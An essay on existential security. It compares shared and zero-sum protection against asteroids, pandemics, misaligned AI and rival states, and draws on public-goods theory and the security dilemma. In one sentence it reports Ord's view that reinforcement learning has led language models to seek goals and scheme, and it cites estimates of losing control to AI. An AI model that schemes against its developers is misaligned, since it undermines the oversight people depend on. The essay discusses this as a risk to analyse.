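# Which Parts of Existential Security Are Zero-Sum and Which Are Shared

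## Existential security and whose survival it means

Existential security is a condition in which the risk of human extinction or irreversible collapse is low and stays low. The term belongs to the study of existential risk, a small field that took shape in the early twenty-first century around dangers that could end humanity or cripple it for good, such as asteroid impacts, engineered pandemics, nuclear war and AI systems that nobody can control. Some protection against these dangers helps everyone. Deflecting an asteroid, for example, protects even the countries that did not pay for the mission. Other measures that governments take in the name of survival, especially arming against a rival, put someone else in more danger. A contest is zero-sum if one side's gain exactly equals the other's loss. How much of existential security is zero-sum and how much is shared depends first on whose survival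 is at stake.

### What the term means

The best-known definition of existential security comes from the philosopher Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020). Ord defines an existential risk as one that threatens to destroy humanity's long-term potential, whether through extinction, an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation, or an inescapable dystopia. Existential security is the state of having put these risks behind us. *What is existential security?*, a commentary on the book, describes reaching that state as both getting through the dangers of the next few decades and building norms and institutions that keep later dangers small.

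The "stays low" half of the definition is the demanding one. Suppose humanity got the risk down to 1% per century and held it there. It would then last another 100 centuries on average, which is about 5% of the time *Homo sapiens* has already managed. Now suppose that the risk shrinks by a tenth every century, from 1% to 0.9% to 0.81% and so on. The chance of surviving every century, however many there are, is

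(1 − 0.01) × (1 − 0.009) × (1 − 0.0081) × … ≈ 0.905

The product stays that high because the risks, added up over all time, come to only 10%. A constant risk would also work if it were small enough. By the commentary's calculation, a risk of 1 in 100 trillion per year gives a total of about 1% over a trillion years. Security therefore depends on the total risk over all time, which Ord compares to a budget that the generations have to divide among themselves and cannot top up.

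In the same year, the political scientist Nathan Sears used the phrase differently. *Existential Security* (Sears 2020) proposed it as a framework for security policy that would compete with the "national security" governments already practise. Security theorists call what a policy protects its "referent object". For national security, this is the state. Sears's framework protects humankind instead, and he argued that treating threats to humankind as matters of national security could make those threats worse.

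Sears's later dissertation, summarised in *Nathan A. Sears (1987-2023)*, a memorial page that collects his work, starts from the idea that an issue becomes a security matter when leaders persuade people that it threatens the survival of something they value, and so justifies exceptional measures. Leaders can present the threat as one to humanity or to the nation. Sears studied the attempt to put atomic energy under international control (1942–1946), the negotiation of the Biological Weapons Convention (1968–1972) and the politics of AI since 2014. He concluded that the outcome depends on whether the great powers are in agreement or rivalry, since no world body can act for humanity, and that when the national framing prevails, fear of the other side outweighs fear of the common threat.

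Lewis-Jones (2025), in *Addressing Humanity's failure to establish Existential Security*, applies Sears's idea to nuclear weapons and borrows a distinction from the political theorist Thomas Doyle between national security, which is security *against* an adversary, and common security, which is security *with* a would-be adversary. Lewis-Jones thinks that existential security needs the second kind, and probably the abolition of nuclear weapons, but concedes that it will fail unless states come to see it as serving their own national interest. If governments will protect humanity only when doing so also protects them, redefining security around humanity does not end their rivalries.

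Ord's existential security is a condition of the world that one could in principle measure as a probability, while for Sears and Lewis-Jones it is also a way of doing policy. All three are concerned with humanity's survival, which is different from a state's. The collapse of the Austro-Hungarian Empire at the end of the First World War was a catastrophe for its rulers but did not destroy humanity's long-term potential. Many other states have ended without ending humanity, although no state could survive human extinction. A government that fears its own end more than anything else may therefore accept gambles that make no sense for the species. Lewis-Jones sees nuclear deterrence as such a gamble, and cites a war game of a US–Chinese conflict over Taiwan in which 3 of 15 runs ended in a strategic nuclear exchange with hundreds of millions of casualties.

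### Kissinger's maxim

Henry Kissinger gave the classic statement of the competitive view decades earlier in *A World Restored*, a study of European diplomacy after Napoleon. He observed that any power that could have everything it wished for would want absolute security, a world with no foreign danger. But he argued that one power can be absolutely secure only if every other power is absolutely insecure.

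A state cannot plan its defence around its neighbours' intentions, because intentions change, so it has to plan around their capabilities. It is therefore completely secure only if they are unable to harm it. Kissinger likewise defines absolute security as the neutralisation of the opponent. This would leave the state's neighbours at its mercy, and none of them would freely agree to that, which is why Kissinger thought only conquest could bring it about. A stable peace leaves every power only partly secure and a little dissatisfied with the settlement.

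Notice that this is a claim about the extreme. Kissinger did not hold that every gain in safety for one state costs another state the same amount, and a settlement of the kind he admired can leave all its members safer than a war would. (The milder trouble, in which the means a state uses to become safer make other states less safe, has a name of its own, the security dilemma.)

By Kissinger's definition, the maxim almost certainly applies only to danger from other states, because the argument needs an opponent who also wants to be safe, and an asteroid is not one. If a country could make itself perfectly safe from asteroids by deflecting any that came near, no one else would be less safe from asteroids as a result. The same is true of a virus that crosses over from bats. Competition can still arise around these dangers, but for a different reason.

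### One possessor or many

Whether existential security is zero-sum or shared depends on who does the securing, and for whom. If the aim is to secure humanity as a whole, there is no second humanity to compete with. Knowing how to deflect an asteroid is then a nonrival good, one that a party can use without leaving less for others. Generations could still be said to compete, since a century that uses up Ord's risk budget leaves less for later ones, though the people of those later centuries have not yet been born. A state, bloc or company that sets out to secure itself, however, may want to be ahead of others, and a lead is a positional good, whose value to its holder depends on how much of it others have.

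Imagine a pandemic far deadlier than Covid, and an island state with plenty of farmland that shuts its ports in the first week. It turns refugees away, buys up the early vaccine doses and stops exporting grain. Its people survive, but almost everyone else dies.

The policy is a clear success as national security. It may also have worked on Ord's definition, provided that the islanders are numerous and capable enough to rebuild, because humanity would then have escaped both extinction and permanent collapse. Without the closed ports, perhaps nobody would have survived. But the result was about as bad as it could be for the people outside, and the island was partly responsible. The quarantine did them little harm, except for those who might have found refuge on the island. Keeping the vaccine and the grain did more, because other people went without every dose and shipload that the island kept.

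So protection can raise humanity's odds of survival without being shared protection, which lowers the danger to others as well as to whoever provides it. A single estimate of humanity's chances doesn't show who is protected. Governments have given some reason to worry about this. In *The Precipice Revisited*, a talk from February 2024, Ord recalled that he had expected people to unite against a clear and present danger. Covid brought some unity for a few months, but then opinion split along the old national and political lines.

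Competition can also enter when somebody secures humanity on their own terms. In *Existential security*, a reply to Sears, Hobson and Corry (2023) ask who gets to define the "humanity" that needs protecting, and warn that the phrase could license "a hegemonic set of interests posing as humanity". Their worry has precedent, since people have done a good deal of killing in the name of humanity and civilisation. They also apply it to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's "vulnerable world hypothesis", which they read as leading to worldwide surveillance and pre-emptive policing. Ord's definition partly answers them because it counts an inescapable dystopia as an existential catastrophe, so a tyranny that kept everybody alive for ever would not qualify as existential security. But someone has to judge which arrangements are dystopian, and a power strong enough to impose its protection on the world would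 be well placed to make that judgement. The objection undermines the assumption that anyone who pursues humanity's survival does so on everyone's behalf, but not the goal itself.

### Four sources of danger

The room for competition therefore depends on where the danger comes from. Four sources matter most: nature, pandemics, misaligned AI (an AI system that pursues goals its developers and users did not intend) and rival states. In 2020 Ord roughly estimated the odds of existential catastrophe from each over the following hundred years, in the book and in an interview with Wiblin, Koehler and Harris (2020), *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures*. The 2024 talk reviewed some of these estimates.

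| Source | Ord's estimate, 2020 | Ord's view, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Nature, all hazards together | about 1 in 10,000 | not reviewed |
| Natural pandemics | about 1 in 10,000 | not reviewed separately |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 | mixed |
| Misaligned AI | 1 in 10 | mixed |
| Rival states: nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 | up |
| Rival states: great-power war by any route | more than 1 in 100 | not reviewed |

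Ord's estimate of total existential risk was 1 in 6, with engineered pandemics and AI making up roughly four-fifths of it. He put climate change at 1 in 1,000 and now thinks the risk is lower. These are one person's judgements, and *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* reports that Ord asked readers to treat them as accurate only to the order of magnitude.

The figure for natural risk is the best supported. Our species has existed for about 2,000 centuries. If natural hazards had carried a 1% risk of extinction per century, the chance of surviving this long would have been about two in a billion, so the true risk must be far lower. There is no such record for dangers that people have only recently learned to create. The AI figure is the product of two guesses, a 50% chance that people build something more intelligent than humanity this century and a 20% chance that, if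 they do, they lose control of their future.

In 2024 Ord gave no new numbers, saying that the old ones were heavily rounded and none had moved far. Ord thought nuclear risk had risen because of Russia's invasion of Ukraine and the likelihood of a new arms race. Covid had shown that several vaccines could be ready within a year, compared with a previous record of ten years, but it had also exposed weak institutions, and governments had spent disappointingly little on preparing for the next pandemic. AI companies were racing one another, but governments had begun to pay attention to AI. Ord was also somewhat reassured that language models were not inherently agents with goals of their own. That is less reassuring now. In a November 2025 podcast episode, *Will AI Destroy Humanity?* (2025), Ord described how reinforcement learning had led such models to seek goals and even to scheme.

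Others now give higher figures for AI. The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving (2026), in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, puts the chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone at about 50%. Evan Hubinger, a senior safety researcher at the AI company Anthropic, has said over 10%. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, quotes Hubinger's figure while mocking the habit of making up a number when there are too many considerations to hold in one's head. The criticism has some merit, but the ranking of risks would hold even if the estimates were far off. If Ord's figures for AI and engineered pandemics were divided by ten, they would still be 100 times and about 33 times his figure for all natural risks. The largest risks come from humans, who have rivals, so existential security is not mostly a matter of protection against natural threats such as asteroids.

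The four sources also overlap. Ord attributes more than a percentage point of risk to great-power war but only a tenth of a point to nuclear war, so most of the risk from great-power war must come through other dangers that it would create or worsen. A government might build a misaligned AI because it skimped on testing for fear that another government would finish first. An engineered pandemic might begin with an accident in a laboratory doing well-intentioned research, a cult that wants to kill everyone, or a rival state's weapons programme. Ord told Wiblin and colleagues that the laboratories worried him least of these, since their altered germs differ little from the wild kind, whereas militaries try to make diseases much worse and have far more resources than terrorists. Japan, for example, used bubonic plague against China in the Second World War. A treaty against biological weapons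 had inspired its weapons programme, on the reasoning that they must be worth having if the Western powers felt the need to outlaw them.

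## Zero-sum, positional, rival and shared goods

Someone who calls security zero-sum may mean any of four things about a country's protection: that it puts another country in danger, that the country can keep it to itself, that it uses up something others need, or that it loses its value once everyone has it. A measure can have any one of these properties without the others. Economists and philosophers have named these properties, mostly while studying ordinary goods such as rice, streetlights and beach houses.

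### Public goods and their opposites

In 1954 Paul Samuelson set out a theory of government spending on "collective consumption goods" (Pickhardt, *Fifty Years after Samuelson's "The Pure Theory of Public Expenditure"*, 2009). Their distinguishing feature is that they are nonrival. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods* gives the example of a Bruckner symphony, which Sally can enjoy without reducing Bob's enjoyment. Economists call goods like rice rivalrous, because Bob can't eat rice that Sally has eaten. The term does not refer to rivalry between states.

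A few years later Richard Musgrave proposed another test, whether anyone can stop people from using the good. Land is excludable because its owner can fence it, but street lighting is not, because if Bob pays for a streetlight, Sally next door sees by it too. Modern textbooks define a public good as one that is both nonrival and non-excludable. They usually credit Samuelson with this definition, but Desmarais-Tremblay's *Musgrave, Samuelson, and the crystallization of the standard rationale for public goods* traces both the definition and the resulting table of four types to Musgrave.

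| | Using it leaves less for others | Using it leaves no less for others |
|---|---|---|
| **The owner can keep others out** | Private good: bread, a dose of vaccine | Club good: cable television, a secret vaccine recipe |
| **Nobody can keep others out** | Common-pool good: fish in the open sea | Public good: a lighthouse, the eradication of a disease |

Vaccination appears in three of the four cells because the dose, the recipe and the eradication of the disease are different goods. It therefore makes little sense to ask whether "vaccines" are a public good.

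Musgrave described a weakness of public goods in a 1939 footnote. If thousands of people pay for a service and one of them stops, the service hardly shrinks and that person is better off. If everyone reasons this way, the money runs out. Economists now call this free riding, and governments deal with it by making people pay taxes. No world government can do the same to countries, as the economist Scott Barrett explains in the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006). A state can tax and conscript its citizens to provide national defence, but a treaty binds only the countries that choose to join it.

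A good can be public for one group and not for another, so it always matters which group is meant. National defence, the textbook example of a public good, is public only for the people inside the border. An army that protects one resident of a country also protects the others, but it may give a neighbouring country no protection at all, or may be intended for use against it.

Rivalry and excludability don't show whether an effect is good or bad. Radioactive fallout is also nonrival and non-excludable, because one person's exposure doesn't reduce anyone else's and nobody can opt out. Economists call such harms public bads. The table therefore can't show whether a measure is shared protection.

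### Security as a commodity

Security can fall into more than one cell of the table. In *Security*, the political scientist Elke Krahmann (2008) classifies it by what people mean when they say they are secure. If they mean that a threat is gone, security comes from prevention and is a public good. Once doctors have wiped out plague in a region, everyone there is free of it, including newcomers. If they mean that the threat exists but something is holding it off, security comes from deterrence and is a club good. A burglar alarm works as well for ten residents as for two, and NATO's promise of mutual defence survived the admission of new members, but these don't cover the house next door or countries outside the alliance. If they mean that they would survive an attack or disaster, security comes from things like bulletproof vests and nuclear shelters, which are private goods.

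A company can charge only for something it can withhold. Krahmann argues that if security becomes a commodity, the supply will shift from prevention towards deterrence and survival. Prevention is also hard to bill for, because the seller can't easily show that it worked. A security firm, unlike a government, makes money when its customers become more frightened.

By 2003 the United States had about a million private security guards and 650,000 police officers. The American industry's trade association listed 26 market sectors, from burglar alarms to outdoor protection, and none involved security that benefits non-customers. In Iraq, after the 2003 invasion, private firms guarded their clients' staff and convoys, while hardly anyone did much about the small arms freely available to the population. Krahmann uses these cases to illustrate a hypothesis, not to test it. That seems right, since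 companies might hire guards simply because the police are busy.

The incentive also exists without a market. A government that answers only to its own citizens is in much the same position as the security firm. It can reserve a stockpile for them, but it cannot stop other countries from benefiting when a disease is absent. Barrett makes a similar point about bioterrorism. A released germ could reach any country, so each country gets only a fraction of the benefit of its own prevention efforts and cannot count on every other country to make the same effort. Each will therefore tend to spend too little on prevention and more on limiting the damage at home, for example by storing vaccine.

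One of the two problems with Krahmann's scheme is that she uses "rival" for three different things. When police officers leave their usual districts to guard a G8 summit, those districts have fewer officers, which is rivalrous consumption in the ordinary sense. When a householder buys a gun, criminals may turn to an unarmed neighbour instead, which moves an existing danger to someone else. When a state strengthens its army, it creates a new danger for its enemies. Hiring more police would fix the shortage in the first case, but adding more soldiers would increase the danger in the third.

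The absence of a threat is a public good only among those who are not themselves the threat. Everyone can share in the absence of a virus. But if the threat is another state, one way to remove it is Kissinger's route of conquest, and the conquered would not share in the benefit.

### How contributions add up

Even when everyone wants the same protection, someone has to supply it. How hard that is depends on how the separate contributions combine. Economists used to assume that they simply add up. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, described two alternatives. If X is the amount of the good that everybody gets and x₁, x₂ and so on are the contributions, then:

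- Sum: X = x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ
- Weakest link: X = the smallest of x₁, x₂, …, xₙ
- Best shot: X = the largest of x₁, x₂, …, xₙ

Cutting greenhouse gas emissions follows the sum rule, because a tonne cut anywhere has the same effect. A dyke around a low-lying island is a weakest-link good if each farmer builds the stretch along their own land, since the sea comes in at the lowest point. Deflecting an asteroid is a best-shot good, because one successful mission is enough and failed missions add nothing to it.

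Hirshleifer showed that free riding is a milder problem for weakest-link goods than for ordinary public goods, and a worse one for best-shot goods. A farmer who skimps on the dyke floods their own fields along with everyone else's, but someone who expects a neighbour to provide the best shot has no reason to try. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, had people play games of all three types and found the pattern the theory predicts. Hirshleifer also thought that people behave so unselfishly in disasters because shirking is self-defeating when a community's survival depends on each member doing their duty.

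Hirshleifer's (1985) correction shows that interests can conflict even within a weakest-link good. Suppose one farmer thinks a two-metre dyke is worth the labour and another would like three metres. Both will build to two, because the second farmer gains nothing by going higher alone. Between two and three metres, one farmer can gain only at the other's expense. Many international negotiations are about this kind of disagreement, in which everyone wants the good but they differ over how much of it to provide.

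Barrett built on these types in *Why Cooperate?* (2007), a book about global public goods. AI Impacts (2016), a research project on the future of AI, reproduces the book's table of five types. Three are Hirshleifer's under slightly different names. The other two are coordination, where countries need to do the same thing (such as using one standard for measuring time), and mutual restraint, where they need to refrain from something. Barrett's examples of mutual restraint include the non-use of nuclear weapons. Nobody has to pay for restraint, but it is hard to enforce because each country may prefer that only the others hold back.

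Barrett is more hopeful about best-shot goods than Hirshleifer. If the country with the most to gain from a project would benefit by more than the project costs, it will probably pay for the whole thing, and everyone else will benefit for free. The United States gained enough from polio vaccines to justify developing them on its own. If no country would gain that much alone but their combined benefits exceed the cost, they have to share the cost, as European countries did for the particle physics laboratory CERN. Their results are compatible because Barrett asks whether an all-or-nothing project will be built, while Hirshleifer asks how the total provided compares with what would be best for everyone. A country may well build an asteroid defence on its own and still build a smaller one than would be best for the world.

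In a *Book Review* (2009) of *Why Cooperate?*, Anomaly argues that Barrett stretches the idea of a public good too far by applying it to the protection of human rights. Barrett's reason is that people everywhere suffer in sympathy with the victims of abuse. But if our knowledge of a massacre were what made it bad, covering it up would be a public good too. Anomaly thinks the concept is useful only for outcomes that people can recognise as beneficial whatever their moral views. Avoiding an asteroid impact is such an outcome. Many proposed arrangements for protecting humanity are more like the cases Anomaly objects to, because people disagree about whether they are beneficial.

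### Positional goods

Some goods are desirable mainly because other people have less of them. The economist Fred Hirsch called these "positional goods" in *Social Limits to Growth* (1976). He contrasted them with material goods, which become available to more people as the economy grows. Growth doesn't create more beachfront or allow more than one person to lead a political party. Who gets the beach house therefore depends on relative wealth. Hirsch concluded that competition for positional goods is a zero-sum game in which "what winners win, losers lose".

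Thirty years later the philosophers Harry Brighouse and Adam Swift redefined a positional good as one whose value to its owner depends on the owner's place in the distribution of that good. A master's degree is positional under this definition because it helps an applicant less when every other applicant has one. Hirsch's definition excludes it because universities can award as many degrees as they like, so the supply isn't fixed. Brighouse and Swift still described positional goods as having a "zero-sum aspect".

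The philosopher Yvette Drissen argues in *A Losing Game* that this was a mistake. With Hirsch's goods, one side's gain does equal the other's loss, because if one person gets the last plot on the beach (+1), somebody else does not (−1). But Brighouse and Swift's definition is about how much the good is worth to its owner, and those amounts need not cancel out.

If Ana and Ben both want to lead their party and Ana wins, her gain may not equal his loss. If the value of the job depends on how much they care about it, the contest is zero-sum only if they wanted it equally badly. If Ana had dreamed of it all her life and Ben was lukewarm, she gains more than he loses. Gains and losses can also differ if value is objective and consists in the access that a good gives to other things, such as power or a decent place to live. When rich households compete to own the biggest house in the street, the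 winner gains a little prestige, but the competition drives up prices and may force poorer people out of the neighbourhood.

Drissen argues that positional competition is always win-lose but hardly ever zero-sum. Win-lose means that one party can gain only if another loses, which Drissen says is what the philosophers were trying to describe. The gain and the loss need not be equal. When the winner gains 5, the loser might lose 1 or 10. Drissen grants that competition may be zero-sum if we count only status and the total amount of status is fixed, since any status one person gains must then come from somebody else. But nobody owns status by itself. It comes attached to a job, a house or a degree, and we care about the competition because of what the status is attached to.

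Game theorists might still count the contest between Ana and Ben as zero-sum. They usually measure each player's payoffs on a separate scale, as one thermometer might use Celsius and another Fahrenheit, so they can rescale one player's payoffs without changing the game. If the only possible results are that Ana wins or Ben wins, then +5 and −10 can become +5 and −5, which sum to zero.

This reply is much weaker when applied to security. The chance of being destroyed is measured on a common scale, so a tenth of a percentage point means the same for either side. There are also more than two possible outcomes. Two states can both be safe or both be ruined, and rescaling their payoffs cannot turn an outcome they both dread into a win for one of them.

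Drissen counts nations among the parties that can compete for positional goods, and the argument largely applies to them. Military rank is like the pie of fixed size. If one state has 60% of two states' combined firepower, the other has 40%, and neither can increase its share except at the other's expense. But states want a larger share for the safety they hope to get from it, and that safety is not zero-sum, though power relative to a rival may be. If both states scrapped nine-tenths of their warheads, their shares would stay the same, but a war between them would kill far fewer people.

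Many goods are only partly positional. Drissen notes that a big house keeps the rain off however big the neighbours' houses are. Similarly, a national grain reserve feeds people through a bad winter however much other countries have stored, although it may also give the government some leverage over hungrier neighbours.

A contest made up entirely of win-lose moves can leave all its participants worse off than when they started, in which case they would all gain by stopping together. Hirsch illustrated the problem with a crowd: "If everyone stands on tiptoe, no one sees better." If they all stood flat again, everyone would see just as well and nobody's feet would hurt. Drissen therefore goes too far when she says that win-lose competition makes it impossible to improve anyone's position without worsening someone else's. That is true of a single move, but not always of the whole contest.

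### Two states and three measures

An example with invented numbers makes the distinctions easier to keep apart, though its asteroid risk is much too high. Two states, A and B, face three dangers. In any year, an asteroid has a 0.01% chance of destroying A, a pandemic has a 0.10% chance and an attack by B has a 0.20% chance, for a total of about 0.31%. B faces the same risks, with A as the attacker. A is considering three measures, which would change the yearly risks by the following amounts, in percentage points.

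| Measure | Change in A's risk | Change in B's risk | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asteroid defence | −0.005 | −0.005 | −0.010 |
| Hoarded vaccine | −0.05 | 0 | −0.05 |
| New weapons | −0.04 | +0.06 | +0.02 |

The asteroid defence is shared protection, but it adds the least to A's own safety. The vaccine adds ten times as much and the weapons eight times as much. If all three cost the same, A would buy the vaccine first, the weapons second and the asteroid defence last, even though the weapons do the two states together more harm than good.

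The vaccine doesn't help or harm B, so it is neither shared nor win-lose. But the zero in B's column is correct only if none of the doses would otherwise have gone to B.

The weapons are win-lose but not zero-sum, because they lower A's risk by 0.04 points and raise B's by 0.06. If B buys the same weapons, with the same effects in reverse, each state gains 0.04 points of safety from its own weapons and loses 0.06 to the other's. Both end up 0.02 points worse off than if neither had armed, which can't happen in a two-player zero-sum game, where one side's loss is the other's gain. Agreeing not to buy the weapons would spare each state that 0.02 points of risk a year, so it is a shared good of the type Barrett calls mutual restraint.

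Whether a measure does more good than harm also depends on what one is adding up. Suppose A has 50 million people, B has 10 million, and nobody survives the destruction of their state. A's weapons then save an average of 20,000 lives a year in A and cause 6,000 more deaths a year in B. They do net harm if one adds up points of risk, but they save a net 14,000 lives a year. Drissen observes that a utilitarian, who adds up everyone's welfare and counts each person equally, would have to be indifferent to any contest that was truly zero-sum. In this example, a utilitarian would have to approve of A's weapons, at least until B responded. If B bought the same weapons, the two populations together would lose an average of 12,000 more lives a year than if neither side armed.

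If A carries out all three measures and B does nothing, A's yearly risk falls from 0.31% to 0.215% and B's rises from 0.31% to 0.365%. The sum of the two risks falls from 0.62% to 0.58%, so looking only at the total would hide the increase in B's risk.

### Three questions to ask of any measure

The example suggests three questions, which apply equally well to a telescope, a vaccine or a missile:

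1. Does it change the danger to others, and in which direction?
2. Can its owner keep others from having it?
3. Does its value to the owner fall when others have it too?

Only the first question decides whether a measure is shared protection. Suppose a country builds embankments along a river and sends its floodwater downstream. Its neighbours there are now in more danger, but the embankments would work just as well if those neighbours built their own. Embankments can therefore be win-lose without being positional, and there is no reason for them to set off a race.

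Whether state A can exclude state B from a good affects A's bargaining power and who will pay for the good. A can offer its spare vaccine to B in exchange for something, or withhold it. A can't withhold the protection of an asteroid defence that covers the whole planet, which is one reason it might hope B will build one first. A measure's benefit can also be excludable when its harm is not. A can decide which allies its new weapons will defend, but B can't opt out of the added danger from them.

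A good can become less valuable to one party, A, when another, B, has it too, and this can happen in two ways. If B already has a working asteroid defence, a second one is worth much less to A, but only because B's defence has removed most of the danger. A is no less safe, and is better off than if it had needed its own. If B copies A's weapons, A's weapons also lose much of their value, but A is back in danger. A therefore has a reason to want B not to have the weapons, but no such reason in the case of the asteroid defence.

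## Security against rival states

Security against another state is positional when it comes from being stronger than that state, because it shrinks as the other state grows stronger. Both states can share the security that comes from things like a border that is hard to cross or a low chance of war. Most armaments provide some of both kinds. Scholars of international relations have disagreed for decades about how far states can rely on shared security and stop competing for strength.

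### Window bars and navies

The political scientist John Herz named the security dilemma in *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma* (1950). Groups that live side by side with no authority above them have to worry that the others will attack, dominate or annihilate them. They gather power to protect themselves, but each group's power makes the rest less secure and "compels them to prepare for the worst". This can happen even if nobody wants a war. Herz regarded the nuclear standoff of 1950 as only the extreme form of a problem as old as human society.

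In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, Jervis (1978) worked out when the dilemma is severe and when it is mild. He contrasts states with people in a country that has laws and police. Someone there who fears burglars can put bars on the windows, avoid dark streets or move to a better neighbourhood, and only criminals have reason to be alarmed. The bars may send a burglar next door, but they don't help their owner rob the neighbours.

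A navy, by contrast, can threaten other states even when it is built for defence. Britain needed a fleet large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but any fleet that could do that could also raid other countries' coasts, stop their trade and cut them off from their colonies. Between the world wars, Ramsay MacDonald told the Japanese that nobody wanted Japan to be insecure. Jervis doesn't question what the British wanted, but points out that the Japanese still had to live with the consequences of British policy.

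When Germany built a powerful fleet before the First World War, the British foreign secretary, Edward Grey, complained to the king that if it ever became superior to Britain's, the German army could conquer Britain, whereas no British naval victory would bring Britain any nearer to Berlin. Jervis calls this half correct. The German fleet was an anti-British weapon, but the Germans knew that the British navy could threaten their colonies and trade in every quarrel.

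### What more arms can buy

A simple formula for contests helps to separate the competitive part of this from the rest. Let *a* and *b* be the arms of two states, A and B. If they fight, A's chance of winning is

p = a / (a + b)

Suppose states A and B each start with one unit of arms, so each has a 1/2 chance of winning. If A doubles its arms, its chance rises to 2/3 and B's falls to 1/3. If B then doubles its arms too, both chances return to 1/2, but each state now spends twice as much on arms.

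A British army memorandum of 1903, which Jervis reprints, applied much the same reasoning to a railway near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. Britain would gain a defensive advantage if it alone built one, while Russia would gain an offensive advantage if it alone did. If both built, the advantages would cancel out, and Britain would have "spent a good deal of money and be no better off". The memorandum still recommended building, since the worst outcome for Britain was that only Russia had a railway. It did not mention the possibility that neither side would build.

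But the chance of winning a war is not the same as security. A state also avoids defeat if there is no war. If *w* is the chance of war over some period, then

A's chance of defeat = w × b / (a + b)

B's chance of defeat = w × a / (a + b)

The two always add up to *w*. If the chance of war is fixed, the situation is therefore zero-sum, because any reduction in A's danger adds the same amount to B's, but it is not zero-sum if the chance of war can change.

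| | Chance of war | A's chance of defeat | B's chance of defeat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal arms | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| A doubles its arms | 10% | 3.3% | 6.7% |
| Both double their arms | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| A doubles its arms and war becomes likelier | 16% | 5.3% | 10.7% |
| Both build stronger defences | 4% | 2% | 2% |

In the last row, stronger defences have cut the chance of war from 10% to 4%. Each side's chance of defeat falls from 5% to 2%, although neither is more likely to win. In the row above it, A has twice B's arms but is still slightly worse off than when the two were equal, because its build-up has made war so much more likely. The build-up makes A less safe if it raises the chance of war above 15%.

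The formula also assumes that every war has a winner. If half of all wars would instead ruin both states, then with equal arms and a 10% chance of war, each state would have a 7.5% chance of ruin or defeat. Doubling its arms would lower A's chance to about 6.7%, half the reduction it got when every war had a winner. If every war would ruin both states, extra arms would help A only by making war less likely.

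Whether A and B can settle on restraint depends partly on what they want. Jervis compares two games. In the Stag Hunt, hunters who work together catch a stag and eat well, but if one runs off after a rabbit, the others go hungry. Everyone's first choice is to cooperate, so only mistrust can prevent it. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player's first choice is to take advantage of the other, so trust alone is not enough. It is unclear from the memorandum which game Britain and Russia were playing, because it contains no comparison between building alone and nobody building.

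Real governments often don't know each other's motives either. The political scientist Charles Glaser argues in *Structural Realism in a more complex world* (2003) that this uncertainty is an essential part of the security dilemma. Without the dilemma, rational states that wanted only security would never get into arms races or wars.

### Cheap defence and recognisable defence

Jervis thought the severity of the dilemma depends on the offence-defence balance, or how easy it is to attack successfully compared with defending, and on whether anyone can tell defensive weapons and policies from offensive ones.

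The balance between offense and defense affects arms races through cost. Suppose a state can offset each dollar its enemy spends on forces with 50 cents. If A spends an extra $100 million, B responds with $50 million, A with another $25 million, and so on. The race ends after A has spent about $133 million and B about $67 million. If it takes $1.50 to offset a dollar, B responds with $150 million, A with another $225 million, and spending keeps growing until one state runs out of money or attacks. Jervis makes this argument without the figures.

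The balance also affects whether a crisis leads to war. When attacking is easier than defending, a frightened government has a reason to strike first, and it knows the other side does too. European leaders in 1914 believed they were in this position because the quick German victories of Bismarck's time had taught them that whoever moved first could disrupt the enemy's mobilisation. But trenches and machine guns gave the defence an overwhelming advantage. If the generals had known this, Jervis writes, they would have rushed for their own trenches instead of the enemy's territory, and each side could have done so without giving the other more reason to attack.

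In the autumn of 1939, the armies on the Western Front behaved roughly like that. France and Britain had learned from the previous war to expect a stalemate, and they hardly considered attacking while the German army was busy in Poland. Their expectation of a stalemate proved wrong the following spring.

Geography often helps the defender, because an attacker has to move soldiers and supplies across an ocean or a mountain range. Jervis thought that anarchy would be much less of a problem if all states were self-sufficient islands. Some governments have also created obstacles. Russia chose a wider railway gauge than its neighbours, which made it harder to supply an invasion in either direction.

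A shift towards offence can sometimes leave states better off. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* (Bressler, Trager and Dafoe, 2024) models two states that choose how much to arm and whether to attack. Both do best when defence has a large advantage, because attacks are difficult and a few weapons are enough to deter them. As the balance shifts towards offence, their welfare falls and then rises again, so a middling balance can be worse for them than one that strongly favours attack. If states start from a balance that strongly favours attack, strengthening defence a little at a time could make them worse off before it makes them better off.

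In Jervis's theory, whether states can tell defensive forces from offensive ones matters more than whether defence has the advantage. A defensive advantage can only make the security dilemma milder, but if defensive forces are no use for attack, a state can protect itself without making anyone else less safe. Peaceful governments can then recognise each other by the weapons they buy. They also get some warning if a neighbour starts buying offensive weapons, and they know which weapons a treaty should ban.

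Diplomats spent much of the period between the world wars trying to separate offensive weapons from defensive ones. Salvador de Madariaga, a Spanish statesman at the disarmament talks, thought it hopeless, since a weapon is offensive or defensive "according to which end of it you are looking at". The British foreign secretary, John Simon, replied that weapons could clearly belong to one category or the other even without a precise line between them. A fort can't be moved into foreign territory, for example, while heavy mobile guns are especially useful for destroying forts. Before the United States entered the First World War, Woodrow Wilson wanted to arm merchant ships only with guns at the stern, so that the ships could not start a fight.

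Many weapons are harder to classify, because their effect depends on where they are and what else the state has. Anti-aircraft missiles can only hit planes that come within range, but Egypt could not have attacked Israel in 1973 without their cover. Fortifications are also hard to classify. In 1936 the German foreign minister predicted that once Hitler's fortifications made it impossible for France to enter Germany, the countries of Central Europe would begin to rethink their foreign policies.

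A peaceful state may also need to be able to attack. After the First World War, France promised to protect its allies in Eastern Europe, and it could keep the promise only by marching into Germany. An army capable of that would have threatened even a peaceful Germany.

### The four worlds

Jervis combined the two variables to get four possible worlds.

| | Attack is easier | Defence is easier |
|---|---|---|
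| **Defence looks like offence** | Doubly dangerous. Example: Europe before 1914, as its leaders understood it | A milder dilemma, in which peaceful states may all be fairly secure. Example: most of history |
| **Defence can be recognised** | No dilemma, but aggression is possible. Example: missile submarines that an enemy could easily find | Doubly stable. Example: Europe before 1914, if its leaders had understood their weapons |

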